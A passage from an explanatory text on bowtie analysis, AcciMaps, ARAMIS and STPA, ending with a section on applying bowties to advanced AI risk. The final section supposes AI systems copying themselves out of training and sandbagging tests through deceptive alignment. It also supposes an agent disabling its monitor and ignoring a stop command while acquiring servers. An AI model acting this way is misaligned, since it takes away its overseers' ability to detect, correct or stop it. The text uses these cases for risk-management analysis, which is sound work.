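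Investigators make recommendations only about the barriers and the underlying causes. Retraining or punishing one technician would leave the next one to make the same mistake, but fixing how the organisation passes on instructions may prevent accidents that have nothing else in common with this one. The method's weakness is that it assumes the underlying cause lies in management. Any large organisation has vague policies and overworked supervisors, so an investigator who looks for an underlying cause will nearly always find one, whether or not it contributed to the accident. It is also not obvious that the search for causes should stop at the company, since its managers work under pressure from customers, competitors and the law.

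### Rasmussen's hierarchy

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen followed those pressures all the way to government. His group at Risø National Laboratory had begun by designing control and safety systems for hazardous plants. Accident records led the group to the psychology of operators, then to the people who planned the operators' work, and eventually to managers and lawmakers. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, arranged all of them in a single hierarchy above the hazardous process. The version in Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, has the same levels and the same traffic between them:

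| Between | Passes down | Passes up |
|---|---|---|
| Government and regulators | Laws | Safety reviews and accident analyses |
| Regulators and company | Regulations | Incident reports |
| Company and management | Company policy | Operations reviews |
| Management and staff | Plans | Logs and work reports |
| Staff and work process | Actions | Observations and data |

For the tank, a law might require safe storage and a regulation might require protection against overfilling. The company then sets a maintenance budget, its managers decide how many people work at night, and one of those people answers the alarm. Each level has to interpret what it receives, because those above cannot know the local details. Information also has to travel back up. Rasmussen, who saw safety as a problem of feedback control, wrote that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." If the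 operator logs a false alarm every night but the log never gets further than the shift manager, the company may go on cutting the budget that would have paid for a new sensor.

The levels also change at different speeds, technology faster than management and management faster than law. American regulators typically needed six to ten years to write detailed rules, so they came to rely more on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. This leaves the details to people who know the plant, but it also requires better information at the upper levels about what those people are doing.

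Rasmussen's main addition to Reason's account was to explain where the weaknesses come from. People at work constantly try small variations in how they do things. They tend to keep the ones that save effort, and managers encourage the ones that save money. Both preferences push practice towards the limit of what is safe. Having several barriers can make this worse, because someone who skips one sees no ill effect while the others hold. How close an operator is to an accident then depends on shortcuts that people in other departments have taken, which the operator may know nothing about.

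His example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Separate groups had made decisions about the ship's equipment, berth design, passenger numbers, the timetable and the crew's working patterns. Each was trying to do its own job cheaply and well, and none could see how the decisions combined. On this view, the final mistake matters less than it seems, because without it another ordinary variation would probably have triggered the accident later. This view also means that safety managers have more to worry about than a fixed set of latent failures, since normal, successful work keeps producing new ones.

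### AcciMaps

Rasmussen and his colleague Inge Svedung developed the AcciMap to draw such accidents, arranging the causes of one accident on six levels. From top to bottom, the levels are government policy, regulators and associations, local government, company planning, physical events and people's actions, and equipment and surroundings.

In one of Rasmussen's examples, a lorry carrying dangerous goods went off a narrow, snowy road. Its tank ruptured and the contents reached a source of drinking water. The lower levels of the map show the speed of the lorry, another lorry blocking the road, a boulder at the roadside and the spill. Arrows lead to these events from transport schedules, the budget for road maintenance, the tank supplier's design practice, the rules on routes for dangerous goods, and national transport policy.

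One box on the AcciMap, labelled "critical event", represents the loss of control of the dangerous cargo and could serve as the top event of a bowtie. The map also has yes-or-no branches that partly serve as barriers, including one for whether the tank's design was effective. It differs from a bowtie in what the arrows from its upper levels mean. An arrow from a tight maintenance budget means only that the budget contributed to the accident, whereas a bowtie could not show the budget as a threat, because it cannot by itself make a lorry run off the road.

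That freedom makes AcciMaps easy to apply but hard to check. *'Remixing Rasmussen'*, by Waterson, Jenkins and colleagues, reviewed 26 studies that used them between 2000 and 2015, in fields from aviation to public health and policing. Fifteen did not explain how the map was built. In most of the others, one or more people drafted the map and colleagues then reviewed it. Without a stated procedure, a reader cannot tell whether a second team would have drawn the same arrows, and Waterson and colleagues cite several earlier papers that raised this doubt.

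### ARAMIS and the quality of management

An AcciMap explains an accident after it has happened, but a depot's operators also need to know how far to trust its alarm before there has been an accident. ARAMIS, a European research project on major chemical hazards that published its user guide in 2004, tried to estimate this by using the results of a management audit to adjust the failure probabilities in a bowtie. Duijm, who worked on the project and later built software based on it, describes the calculation.

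Auditors rate eight aspects of safety management between 0 and 1. They are safety culture, staffing, competence, commitment, communication, procedures, the purchase and installation of equipment, and its maintenance. Each rating has a weight that depends on the type of barrier. For a person responding to an alarm, competence has a weight of 0.72 and staffing 0.58, while equipment maintenance has none. For an automatic device, only the two equipment ratings count. Then:

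R = the sum, over the eight aspects, of (1 − rating) × weight

actual failure probability = (design failure probability)^(1 − R)

The design failure probability is the lowest that the barrier can achieve, when everything that supports it is in order. With perfect ratings, R is zero and the two probabilities are equal.

The user guide's example has ratings of 0.75 for culture, 1 for staffing, 0.86 for competence, 0.8 for commitment, 0.85 for communication and 0.8 for procedures. Applied to the tank alarm, they give:

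R = (0.25 × 0.15) + (0 × 0.58) + (0.14 × 0.72) + (0.2 × 0.2) + (0.15 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.18) = 0.29

An alarm response with a design failure probability of 0.1 would therefore fail with a probability of about 0.195. The automatic shut-off's failure probability rises only from 0.01 to 0.0117, because the example gives equipment purchase a perfect rating and maintenance 0.8. With the earlier figures for deliveries and misdirected transfers, overflows would rise from 0.0006 to about 0.0014 a year. Duijm gets a similar result for a chemical reactor, where the same ratings roughly double the frequency of the worst outcome, a burst vessel.

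This is an advance on copying 0.1 from a standard, because a manager can see which improvement would help which barrier. But when ratings are low, the formula can give a probability above 1, which is impossible. The weights for an alarm response add up to 2.33, so if the auditors rated everything at 0.5, R would be more than 1 and the alarm's failure probability would come out at about 1.5. The formula therefore suits reasonably well-run sites. An analyst would have to cap its results for badly run sites, where the results matter most.

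It also treats management as weakening each barrier separately, so it misses common-cause failures that come from management. Duijm acknowledges that researchers still need to understand this role better.

Duijm's later work moved away from general ratings. ARAMIS used them because outside auditors can only make spot checks, but an analyst who works at the site knows which inspection plan covers which alarm. Duijm's software therefore lets the analyst attach specific measures to specific barriers. McLeod and Randle go further and doubt that a number is worth having in many cases. At a workshop on medical errors, they used a bowtie to study an alarm in the software family doctors use to choose treatments. The participants found many ways the alarm could fail to warn the doctor, and knew that it frequently did. McLeod and Randle thought it would be futile to estimate a failure probability from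 so many interacting causes. For them, the useful result was knowing how much depended on this alarm. Their argument is persuasive for a clinic, but a fuel depot that has to show a regulator how often its tank might overflow still needs a figure.

### The 2018 guidance

The handbook that CCPS and the Energy Institute published in 2018 takes the descriptive approach. It keeps the strict tests for barriers and places human and organisational matters below the barriers. CCPS classes it as a "concept book", meaning that it covers techniques that are not yet standard practice or on which the industry has not agreed. This caution applies especially to the chapter on human factors.

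A barrier's degradation factors, the conditions that weaken it, need to be specific. "The alarm fails" would be useless because it only restates the problem. Manton and colleagues give two factors for the tank alarm. It may have broken unnoticed, which affects detection, or the operators may not respond properly, which affects the decision and the action.

Each factor has safeguards against it. Testing and maintenance guard against the broken alarm. To guard against a poor response, the depot can make the alarm easy to see on the screen, define what the operator must do, check that operators are fit for work, and make sure they understand why the alarm matters. The published handbook renamed safeguards "degradation controls". They do not have to pass the tests for a barrier, so they can include training and procedures.

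CCPS treats the automatic shut-off in the same way. It may fail because nobody inspects it, or because a technician returns it to service incorrectly, as at Buncefield. Competence management and clear operating procedures guard against the technician's error. Both belong to the site's general management system and support dozens of other barriers. CCPS warns that drawing them under every barrier would clutter the diagram, and recommends showing them only where they matter most. This sensibly keeps the diagram readable, but it also hides that many barriers depend on the same few parts of the management system.

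Because of this dependence, Manton and colleagues advise that when several barriers at a site are in poor condition, they should be restored before a new one is added. The cause is probably the site's system of inspection and maintenance, so a new barrier is likely to decay in the same way.

### Bowties underneath bowties

Safeguards can fail too. An operator may not see a clearly displayed alarm if a hundred others are flashing. To show this without filling the main diagram, Manton and colleagues propose a separate, lower-level bowtie for a barrier that deserves closer study. The parts change roles on the way down:

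- The failure of the alarm and the operator's response becomes the new top event.
- The degradation factor "operators fail to respond appropriately" becomes the threat.
- The old top event, the overflow, becomes the hazard.
- The four safeguards move to where the barriers would be, and each gets degradation factors and safeguards of its own.

In the lower diagram, a review that removes unnecessary alarms protects the operator from overload. A "stop culture", in which staff stop work whenever they are worried about safety, protects the response from pressure to keep production going. Supervisors keep operators aware of the alarm's importance, and workload planning gives supervisors time to do this. A third level could examine why supervision might be lacking, including factors such as leadership and recruitment. Manton and colleagues expect two levels to be enough in most cases, with diminishing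 returns after that.

Many companies had previously drawn one general bowtie for "human error", with fatigue, drugs and overwork as causes on the left. They had trouble filling in the consequences on the right, because these depend entirely on what the person was doing. The layered version avoids this problem by starting from a particular barrier against a particular accident. A supervisor can trace a line from workload planning to the alarm and on to the explosion.

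The lower diagram is a bowtie only in a looser sense, however. In the method, a hazard must be present in normal operation, and an overflow is not. The diagram also has almost nothing on its right side, because the consequences are in the main one. Most importantly, the measures along its lines do not have to pass the tests that define a barrier. Four of these safeguards might all depend on the same tired supervisor, so they might not be as strong a defence as four barriers on the main line.

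When the handbook appeared, there was little evidence that the approach worked. Manton and colleagues described it as novel and in the early stages of use. *Management of Human Error in a Safety Case using Bowtie* (Ilizástigui Pérez, 2018) describes a pilot that applied layered bowties to a chlorine plant, and considers using them in workshops to help people understand human error. The plant was still under construction, so the study could not measure any effect on accidents.

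### Two ways to link diagrams

A company can connect its organisation to the tank's bowtie by attaching a degradation factor to a barrier, or by chaining two bowties together so that an event in one becomes a threat in the other. The two links look alike in the diagram, but a degradation factor is something that weakens a barrier, while a threat is a possible cause of the top event.

Suppose the depot cuts its night shift from two operators to one. The cut is a degradation factor and belongs under the alarm, because it does not itself make petrol overflow. If the lone operator misses three alarms in ten instead of one in ten, and a fifth of deliveries arrive at night, the alarm's average failure probability rises from 0.1 to 0.14. The number of deliveries that overrun stays the same.

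To chain bowties, the depot would draw a second one for the computer that displays its tank levels. Its top event is that the readings freeze, perhaps after a power failure or a faulty update. One consequence is that a delivery runs past the tank's capacity because the screen still shows room. This is already a threat in the tank's bowtie, so it links the two diagrams. If the readings freeze twice a year and one freeze in ten leads to an overrun, the chain adds 0.2 overruns a year but does not change the alarm's failure probability.

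But if the alarm runs on the same computer, the frozen readings both start the overrun and silence the alarm. The chain shows only the first effect, so a reader would think the alarm was still available. To show the second, the analyst also has to attach the computer failure to the alarm as a degradation factor. This is a common-cause failure, and using only one kind of link can conceal it.

The layered bowties in the 2018 guidance belong to the first type, although they look like chains. When the alarm fails in the lower diagram, the failure passes up to the alarm's box in the main diagram and does not become a threat there. CCPS lists "bow tie chaining" separately, as an additional use of the method.

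Some organisational decisions make an existing threat more frequent without weakening any barrier or creating a new threat. For example, if a company signs a contract that doubles the number of deliveries, a threat that arises during deliveries will occur about twice as often. Duijm's software partly deals with this by letting analysts attach management measures to initial events as well as to barriers, whereas the CCPS scheme allows them only under barriers.

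Most of what Rasmussen put at the upper levels of his hierarchy, such as laws, budgets and competition, can enter a bowtie only as a degradation factor or as an influence on how often a threat occurs. "Weak regulation" cannot be a threat because it does not cause a petrol spill by itself. A ministry is therefore connected to the tank alarm through several layers of safeguards, and nobody has to show that any of those safeguards would work on its own.

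## Tests of the method and the challenge from systems theory

With the 2018 guidance, a team can show in more detail why a barrier might fail. But Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued since 2004 that some accidents involve no such failure, because parts that all work as specified can be dangerous in combination. If she is right, a bowtie can follow every rule for threats and barriers and still omit a way that an accident could happen.

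### A reactor in which nothing broke

Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) illustrates the point with an accident in England that the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz described in 1982. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a chemical reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser that kept the reaction from overheating. The programmers were told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave everything it controlled as it was and sound an alarm.

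One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and froze the controls. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

The only possible fault was a gearbox short of oil, which did not affect the reaction. The computer, the alarm and the relief valve all worked as designed, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the release. The sociologist Charles Perrow called such events "system accidents". Leveson expects more of them as software takes over the control of machinery, because software doesn't wear out or break. It usually does exactly what its developers intended, and the mistake is in what they intended. A fault tree box labelled "Software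 fails" is therefore useless to a designer.

Backups do not necessarily help, and can add faults of their own. NASA flew an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, in case one contained an error. Every software problem in the flight tests came from the extra program that managed the two versions.

Leveson also objects that the choice of links in a chain of events is subjective. In 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot who wanted a radio beacon called Rozo typed "R" into the flight computer. This selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson gives seven explanations for that step, including the crew's failure to check the entry, a chart that used a different code from the computer's, and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Each is enough to explain the sequence,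 and each would lead a bowtie team to a different barrier.

A presentation published by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, applies the criticism to bowties by name. It treats bowties, rows of dominoes and slices of cheese as different pictures of the same chain of events. The complaint is that other explanations may be more useful for preventing accidents, not that the chain is false.

### STPA in four steps

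Leveson's alternative treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers should keep the whole system within safe limits, and preventing breakdowns is only part of that. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) puts this idea into practice. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps, and the reactor can serve as an example for all of them.

The analysts first agree with the plant's stakeholders on the losses to prevent, such as deaths or pollution. They then define the system states that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. For the reactor, *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, a set of training slides, defines this state as the presence of catalyst in the reactor while no water is flowing through the condenser. Reversing this statement gives the safety constraint that water must flow through the condenser whenever there is catalyst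 in the reactor.

STPA uses "hazard" for a dangerous state that is closer to the top event in a bowtie. A bowtie's hazard has to be present in normal operation. Leveson and Thomas exclude such conditions from STPA hazards, giving "aircraft in flight" as an example, because designers would not try to prevent an aircraft from flying. A team that uses both methods needs to agree on what "hazard" means before it starts.

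The second step is to draw the control structure, a map of who or what controls what. A controller can be a person, a computer or an organisation. It issues commands, receives feedback, and chooses its next command using a "process model", its current picture of what it controls. The reactor's computer sends commands to the catalyst and water valves and receives signals from the plant. The operators supervise the computer, and the map can continue upwards to managers and regulators, much like Rasmussen's hierarchy.

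In the third step, the analysts take each command in turn and look for the circumstances in which it would be unsafe. There are four types of unsafe control action:

| Type | Example for the cooling water |
|---|---|
| A necessary command is missing | The computer does not open the water valve when catalyst enters |
| An unsafe command is given | The computer closes the water valve while the catalyst valve is open |
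| A command has the wrong timing or order | The computer opens the water valve after the reactor has already overheated |
| A command stops too soon or lasts too long | The computer stops increasing the water before there is enough to cool the reaction |

The closed water valve example comes from training slides published by IPA, a Japanese government agency for information technology. The last row describes what happened in England.

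The fourth step is to write causal scenarios, which explain why a controller might act unsafely or why a safe command might have no effect. For example, a flow meter could give a false reading, or a valve could stick. In the scenario for the last row, a fault elsewhere in the plant triggers the rule to freeze everything while the flow of cooling water is still increasing. Once the team has written this down, the remedy is fairly easy. The programmers could exempt the cooling water from the rule, or have the computer finish adjusting the water before it freezes anything else.

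Many scenarios involve a false process model. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a computer that switches off a spacecraft's thrusters in flight because its process model wrongly shows that the craft has landed. Leveson and Thomas give this as the cause of the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The sensors on its legs produced a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this signal, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground.

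Two teams could write quite different scenarios for the same unsafe command. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure for writing them. In Thomas's tests, the procedure made the work more rigorous and repeatable and often exposed previously unknown flaws, but it has more rules and takes longer to teach.

### What a bowtie would make of the reactor

A team drawing a bowtie for the reactor would probably have listed a broken water pump and a stuck valve as threats. It might even have included the rule "freeze the controls and sound the alarm" in a barrier against faults in the plant, although this rule caused the release.

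The team could have added a threat such as "fault signal holds cooling water at a low rate" to the bowtie, but somebody would have had to think of it. Bowtie teams usually rely on experience, past accidents and brainstorming to find threats, so they would probably have missed this accident. STPA, by contrast, requires people to go through every command and every way it can be unsafe.

*Preliminary case report study of training and support needed to conduct bowtie analysis in healthcare* (McLeod, Russell and colleagues, 2021) gives the best reply to Leveson from the bowtie's defenders on this point, which is that a bowtie requires no assumptions about the mechanisms and interactions behind a failure. That is true of threats, which can have any origin, however complicated. It is less true of barriers, because a row of barriers implies that each one helps when it works, or at least does no harm.

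A 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows how a working barrier can do harm. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes how operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance. They were warming it with liquid ethylbenzene, which reacted unexpectedly with the catalyst and produced gas. An automatic system then closed the outlet to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep out excess liquid that had collected. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded.

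In a bowtie, closing the outlet would be a barrier against liquid in the flare. The diagram would not show that closing it also removes the protection against high pressure on another path. An STPA team would be more likely to notice this, because it would have to consider when closing the outlet is unsafe.

Leveson emphasises that the protective equipment at Moerdijk worked as designed. However, there were faults in how the plant was managed. Earlier tests had shown that ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. Similar incidents had also occurred at other Shell sites. Whether this was an accident without failures therefore depends on whether a skipped review counts as a failure. STPA also might not have revealed the reaction in advance, since both the designers and the operators believed it was impossible.

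Defenders of the bowtie can also accept that STPA is better at finding threats and use the bowtie to analyse them afterwards. *STPA and Bowtie risk analysis study for centralized and hierarchical control architectures* (2020) used STPA to find risk scenarios under different ways of coordinating teams of robots, and then used bowties to evaluate and classify the scenarios. This helped in comparing the designs.

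The same could be done for the English reactor. The frozen cooling water flow would become a threat, and the barrier against it might be a temperature switch, independent of the computer, that opens the water valve fully. The bowtie would show the maintenance staff that this switch matters, who has to test it, and what could weaken it. An operator is more likely to use that page than a list of several hundred scenarios. But the page no longer shows the control loop that the threat came from, so if the programmers change the software, someone has to go back to the STPA.

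Some defenders of the bowtie want to change the diagram. In *Building Nonlinear, Systemic Bow Ties, Using Functional Barriers* (2024), Slater and Hill say the bowtie has remained popular because it is a useful, focused prompt for discussion. But they also propose a nonlinear version, and so concede part of Leveson's point.

### Comparisons on the same system

Any comparison must first specify which kind of bowtie it is testing. De Ruijter and Guldenmund's 2016 review, *The bowtie method*, found no consistent approach in the literature. Most of the quantitative bowties joined a fault tree to an event tree and added barriers, but one, the ORM bowtie, calculated risk with a different structure. The qualitative ones used simpler cause-and-effect scenarios, mainly for communication. The reviewers proposed letting the variants coexist rather than choosing one.

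The variety has continued since then. The Health Economics Unit's *Bow tie analysis* (2024), a guide for Britain's National Health Service (NHS), gives checklists as an example of a passive barrier, although a checklist works only when somebody uses it. The guide also includes a "bow tie" that De Oliveira and colleagues made from English hospital records. It shows the illnesses that patients had in the two years before sepsis and the year after, with thicker lines for more patients. The diagram is a useful picture of the data, but it has no barriers.

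The comparison with the clearest counts concerns a small hydroponic installation, where plants grow in water instead of soil and an automatic system manages the water quality. Merrett and colleagues, in *Comparison of STPA and Bow-tie Method Outcomes in the Development and Testing* (2019), applied both methods to guide the design and testing of that system:

| Method | What it produced |
|---|---|
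| Bowtie | 22 preventive barriers and 7 recovery barriers |
| STPA | 204 causal factors, which led to 94 countermeasures |

The STPA results were specific enough to go into the software, hardware and user instructions, while the bowtie gave broad requirements. STPA also identified several hazards with no visible connection to any barrier in the bowtie. The bowtie separated measures that prevent an accident from measures that limit the damage.

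The hazards that appeared only in the STPA are better evidence for it than its total of 94 measures, compared with 29 for the bowtie. The totals are not directly comparable, because one barrier, such as an alarm and the response to it, may require several changes to software and instructions, each of which could count as a countermeasure. The rules for bowties are also meant to keep the number of barriers low.

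Chatzimichailidou, Ward and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of the Bow-Tie and STAMP Approaches to Reduce the Risk*, studied a rare medical accident in which the guidewire that a doctor threads into a large vein before inserting a catheter stays inside the patient. They analysed it separately with a bowtie and with STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, then compared and combined the results. The bowtie gave an overview of who was responsible for each safety measure and which activities kept it working. The STAMP analysis revealed safety constraints that the supervisor of the procedure had not enforced. The researchers found the combination beneficial, which supports using both methods, at least where a hospital has the resources for two analyses.

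In the newest evaluation, from April 2026, Leveson reports a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues that compared STPA with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a plant's design and considers deviations such as "no flow". The study looked at a system that removed carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant. An experienced HAZOP team had examined the system before it went into operation and recommended 436 actions. None was to cut off a certain gas supply when another part of the plant shut down, and this omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

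Jamal and colleagues then had a qualified STPA team analyse the same system using only information from before the fire, without telling the team that a fire had happened. The team anticipated both the cause and the remedy. It was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, spent less than half as much time, and knew the plant less well.

The blind design makes this a stronger test than most, but the choice of plant favoured STPA. The plant had already suffered an incident that its HAZOP missed, so STPA could not do worse than the HAZOP on that incident. A fairer test would choose plants before anyone knew which accidents they would have. The result is also weak evidence about bowties, because a HAZOP is a search for deviations, whereas most bowties start from threats that somebody has already identified.

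Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that in every evaluation STPA had found all the scenarios that the older methods found, and many more. They named fault trees, event trees and HAZOP among the older methods, but not bowties. In 2026 Leveson was more cautious about the process industry, where scientific comparisons are only beginning. She added that published comparisons with HAZOP have often used simple systems and inexperienced STPA teams, which could make STPA look worse than it is.

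### Whether bowties prevent accidents

The studies in hospitals and aviation mostly measure what people learned or wrote down. McLeod and colleagues give the fullest account of how well ordinary staff can use the method. They trained 17 volunteers from 11 organisations in the Scottish health service in a four-hour session. Seven started an analysis, and three of these analyses were finished by the end of the study. A hospital consultant examined errors with gentamicin, an antibiotic that can be toxic. The business manager of a doctors' surgery examined kidney injury that develops unnoticed, and a technical manager examined the disposal of medical devices that still contain patients' data.

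All three drew their diagrams too early, and two began with the wrong top event. The surgery had chosen the patient's death, which usually happens in hospital, where the surgery can do little about it. After meeting an adviser, the team changed this to a patient arriving in hospital with a developing kidney injury that the surgery did not know about. The technical manager had chosen the data breach, which is a consequence, and changed it to staff starting to dispose of a device without knowing that it held data. The department had had two breaches in the previous year, and the revised analysis showed that none of its existing measures was strong enough to count as a barrier.

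McLeod, an adviser who had helped with the analyses, gave the finished versions scores of 78, 88 and 82 per cent on a list of quality criteria. The three people who led the analyses said they understood the risks better than they would have with their usual methods, but they also co-authored the paper. Two of the three analyses did not cover the right-hand side of the bowtie. The study therefore shows that health workers can produce a reasonable partial bowtie with expert help, and that a short course alone is not enough. It did not measure whether patients were safer.

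According to the Health Economics Unit, Kerckhoffs and colleagues studied nine events in an intensive care unit and found 79 missing barriers that staff could have put in place. Of these, 52 concerned moving patients around the hospital, 15 the accidental removal of breathing tubes, and 12 communication. The team made 37 practical recommendations. Mullins and colleagues studied 12 radiotherapy incidents and found that no single check in the clinic's quality programme was as robust as staff had expected. Wierenga and colleagues, working on medication safety in two Dutch hospitals, first identified too many risks to act on, then got better results by examining a few in depth.

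These findings are useful, and the radiotherapy result is an example of the false confidence that a bowtie should expose. But the findings are about missing barriers, and none of them shows that injuries became rarer after the analysis.

The evidence from aviation is weaker still. CAA's *Where did bowtie come from* describes how the British regulator's specialists worked with industry experts to build bowties for the main risks to airlines. It credits the diagrams with promoting a shared understanding of those risks and supporting safety work in Britain and abroad, but gives no accident figures. The regulator no longer offers the templates for download while it redevelops them. CAA's *Keeping bowtie active* describes a completed bowtie as a snapshot that companies must review as their operations change, so even a good diagram may soon stop being useful if nobody maintains it.

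An effect on major accidents would be hard to show because they are rare. Suppose that 1,000 petrol tanks without bowties each overflow 0.0006 times a year, as in the earlier example, and that bowties halve the rate at another 1,000. After ten years, the first group would have about six overflows and the second about three. But if bowties made no difference and there were nine overflows in total, the tanks with bowties would still have three or fewer of them about a quarter of the time. An effect would be easier to show in hospitals, where medication errors and dislodged breathing tubes are common enough to count. A trial could introduce bowties in some wards before others and compare the number of patients harmed.

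## Bowties for the risks of AI systems, 2023 to 2026

When researchers began to propose bowties for advanced AI, the accidents that worried them most had never happened, so nobody could identify the threats and barriers from experience, as hospitals can from past injuries. Most of the resulting diagrams are short illustrations inside longer papers, but they deserve the same checks as a fuel depot's bowtie because researchers drew them for companies and regulators to use.

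### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

Chin used a bowtie in 2022 to map measures against the deployment of a harmful AI system. Koessler and Schuett (2023) made a broader proposal in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. They reviewed ten techniques that AI developers could borrow from fields such as aviation, finance and nuclear power. By "AGI companies" they mean companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or outperforms people at a wide variety of mental tasks. They "recommended" bowties but only "encouraged" STPA, the method that looks for unsafe commands in a control system. STPA is more sophisticated but slow to learn, so they advised companies to start with bowties and turn to STPA for complicated problems.

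In their main example, the top event is that a model copies itself during or just after training. This is a good choice because nobody has come to harm yet and the company may still find the copy. The causes include the model's access to training software or extra hardware, and its ability to persuade people to grant that access. To prevent copying, the company could cut the computers off from outside networks or require several people to authorise access. If a model does copy itself, the company could use automatic searches for copies, physical access controls and an incident response plan.

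Several of these entries would break the rules applied to a bowtie for a petrol tank. Access to spare hardware is a condition, like a wrongly set valve, and has no effect until the model uses it. A response plan is a document and stops nothing by itself. One listed consequence, that the copying goes unnoticed, is a failure of detection and not yet a harm. Access controls appear on both sides of the diagram. If the model copied itself by getting past them, they are a doubtful way to contain the copy, unless the second set protects different machines.

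Koessler and Schuett acknowledged weaknesses in the method. A bowtie assumes a straight line from cause to consequence and ignores interactions, so they thought it unsuitable for problems such as competition between AI companies. It may also only record what people already know. And a good diagram of a company's defences would be useful to an attacker, so the company may have to keep it secret. Secrecy would remove some of the method's appeal, since the bowtie spread through industry largely because everyone at a site could read it.

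*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is a catalogue of risks and countermeasures for general-purpose AI, intended for people who write standards. The text is in the public domain so that regulators can copy it into their own documents. The catalogue includes bowties among the techniques it describes as generally accepted in other industries and possibly useful for AI.

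The catalogue's example starts from a model that can produce harmful output. The top event is that the model gives someone information on how to make a biological weapon. The preventive barriers are filtering the training data and red teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. The "reactive" barriers are checks on customers' identities and a filter on the model's output.

Both reactive barriers should be on the left side of the bowtie. A customer check happens before anyone gets an answer, and an output filter is useful only if it stops the answer from reaching the user. The filter could stay on the right if the top event were that the model generates the information, even if nobody sees it. With the top event as written, the developer has almost nothing on the right, and the remaining barriers belong to others, such as the police or the firms that sell laboratory materials.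 A developer who copied the example would count two recovery barriers that it doesn't have.

### Standards and company safety frameworks

Bowties appear in IEC 31010:2019, a general standard on risk assessment techniques that Koessler and Schuett used as their starting point. The rules written for AI mostly don't specify which method to use. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for developers of the most advanced models to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but does not define these, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), two international standards on AI, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, deal mainly with an organisation's processes and controls.

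The published safety frameworks of AI developers do not appear to use bowties either. A typical framework names some dangerous capabilities, has the company test its models for them, and requires stronger safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. In bowtie terms, these tests measure the hazard but not how often control of it is lost. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) similarly found, in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, that published risk estimates mostly measure what models can do, which should be an input to a risk calculation and not its result.

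Two surveys of the field suggest that the bowtie is still a method AI companies might adopt. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists it and names oil companies and national governments as users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes it in a table of example practices as a well-known way to show where a company can add controls, but the entry names no developer that uses it. Some companies may draw bowties internally without publishing them, which would be understandable given the security problem.

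### A bowtie for loss of control

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit organisation SaferAI, also sketch a bowtie for one of the most serious risks, that people lose control of an AI system. It fills one row of a table that compares techniques, so it is an illustration and not a finished analysis. The entries are:

| Part of the diagram | Entries |
|---|---|
| Threats | Emergent capabilities; rapid, recursive self-improvement; deceptive alignment |
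| Preventive barriers | Red teaming; limits on computing resources; interpretability tools |
| Top event | People lose effective control over a powerful AI agent |
| Recovery barriers | Internationally coordinated shutdown; human-in-the-loop oversight; planned incident response |
| Consequences | The AI pursues its own goals; it acquires new resources; global catastrophe |

An agent here is an AI system that can carry out a series of actions by itself. Emergent capabilities are abilities that a system develops without being trained for them. Recursive self-improvement means a system makes itself more capable, then uses its new abilities to improve itself further. A deceptively aligned model seems to share its developers' aims during training and testing but has different ones.

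Only self-improvement is clearly an event that could bring about the loss of control. A new capability has no effect until the system uses it, and deceptive alignment is a hidden disposition that might never lead to action. A more exact threat would be an agent with access to a company's servers switching off the program that monitors it. Deceptive alignment could then explain why the agent does this. It would also be a degradation factor for red teaming, because a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test will pass. The two entries on the left of the diagram would therefore share a cause and would not be independent.

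Red teaming is not a barrier, because people carry it out before release or on a schedule, like training or maintenance. Interpretability tools, which help researchers see what is happening inside a model, could do the detecting in a barrier, but somebody would still have to decide what the readings mean and have a way to stop the agent. The limit on computing resources is the strongest of the three. Like the wall around a petrol tank, it can restrain the agent even if nobody has noticed a problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, makes the same point about restrictions in general.

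The consequences also need sorting, because only the global catastrophe is plainly a harmful outcome, and it is so broad that no team could choose specific barriers against it. An AI pursuing its own goals against its operators' wishes is close to the top event itself. Acquiring resources is a step towards harm and a good place for a barrier.

### Can human oversight restore control?

The oddest entry is human-in-the-loop oversight as a recovery barrier. The phrase usually means that a system waits for a person's approval before it acts. Once people have lost control of the agent, it no longer waits for approval, so this barrier has already failed. In that sense, the entry belongs on the left of the bowtie, with the preventive barriers.

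It can make sense on the right side of the bowtie if people have lost only some of their control. Suppose a company's agent, which rents and manages cloud servers, ignores a command to stop and keeps renting more. The engineers can no longer control it in the usual way, but they could ask the cloud provider to close the account.

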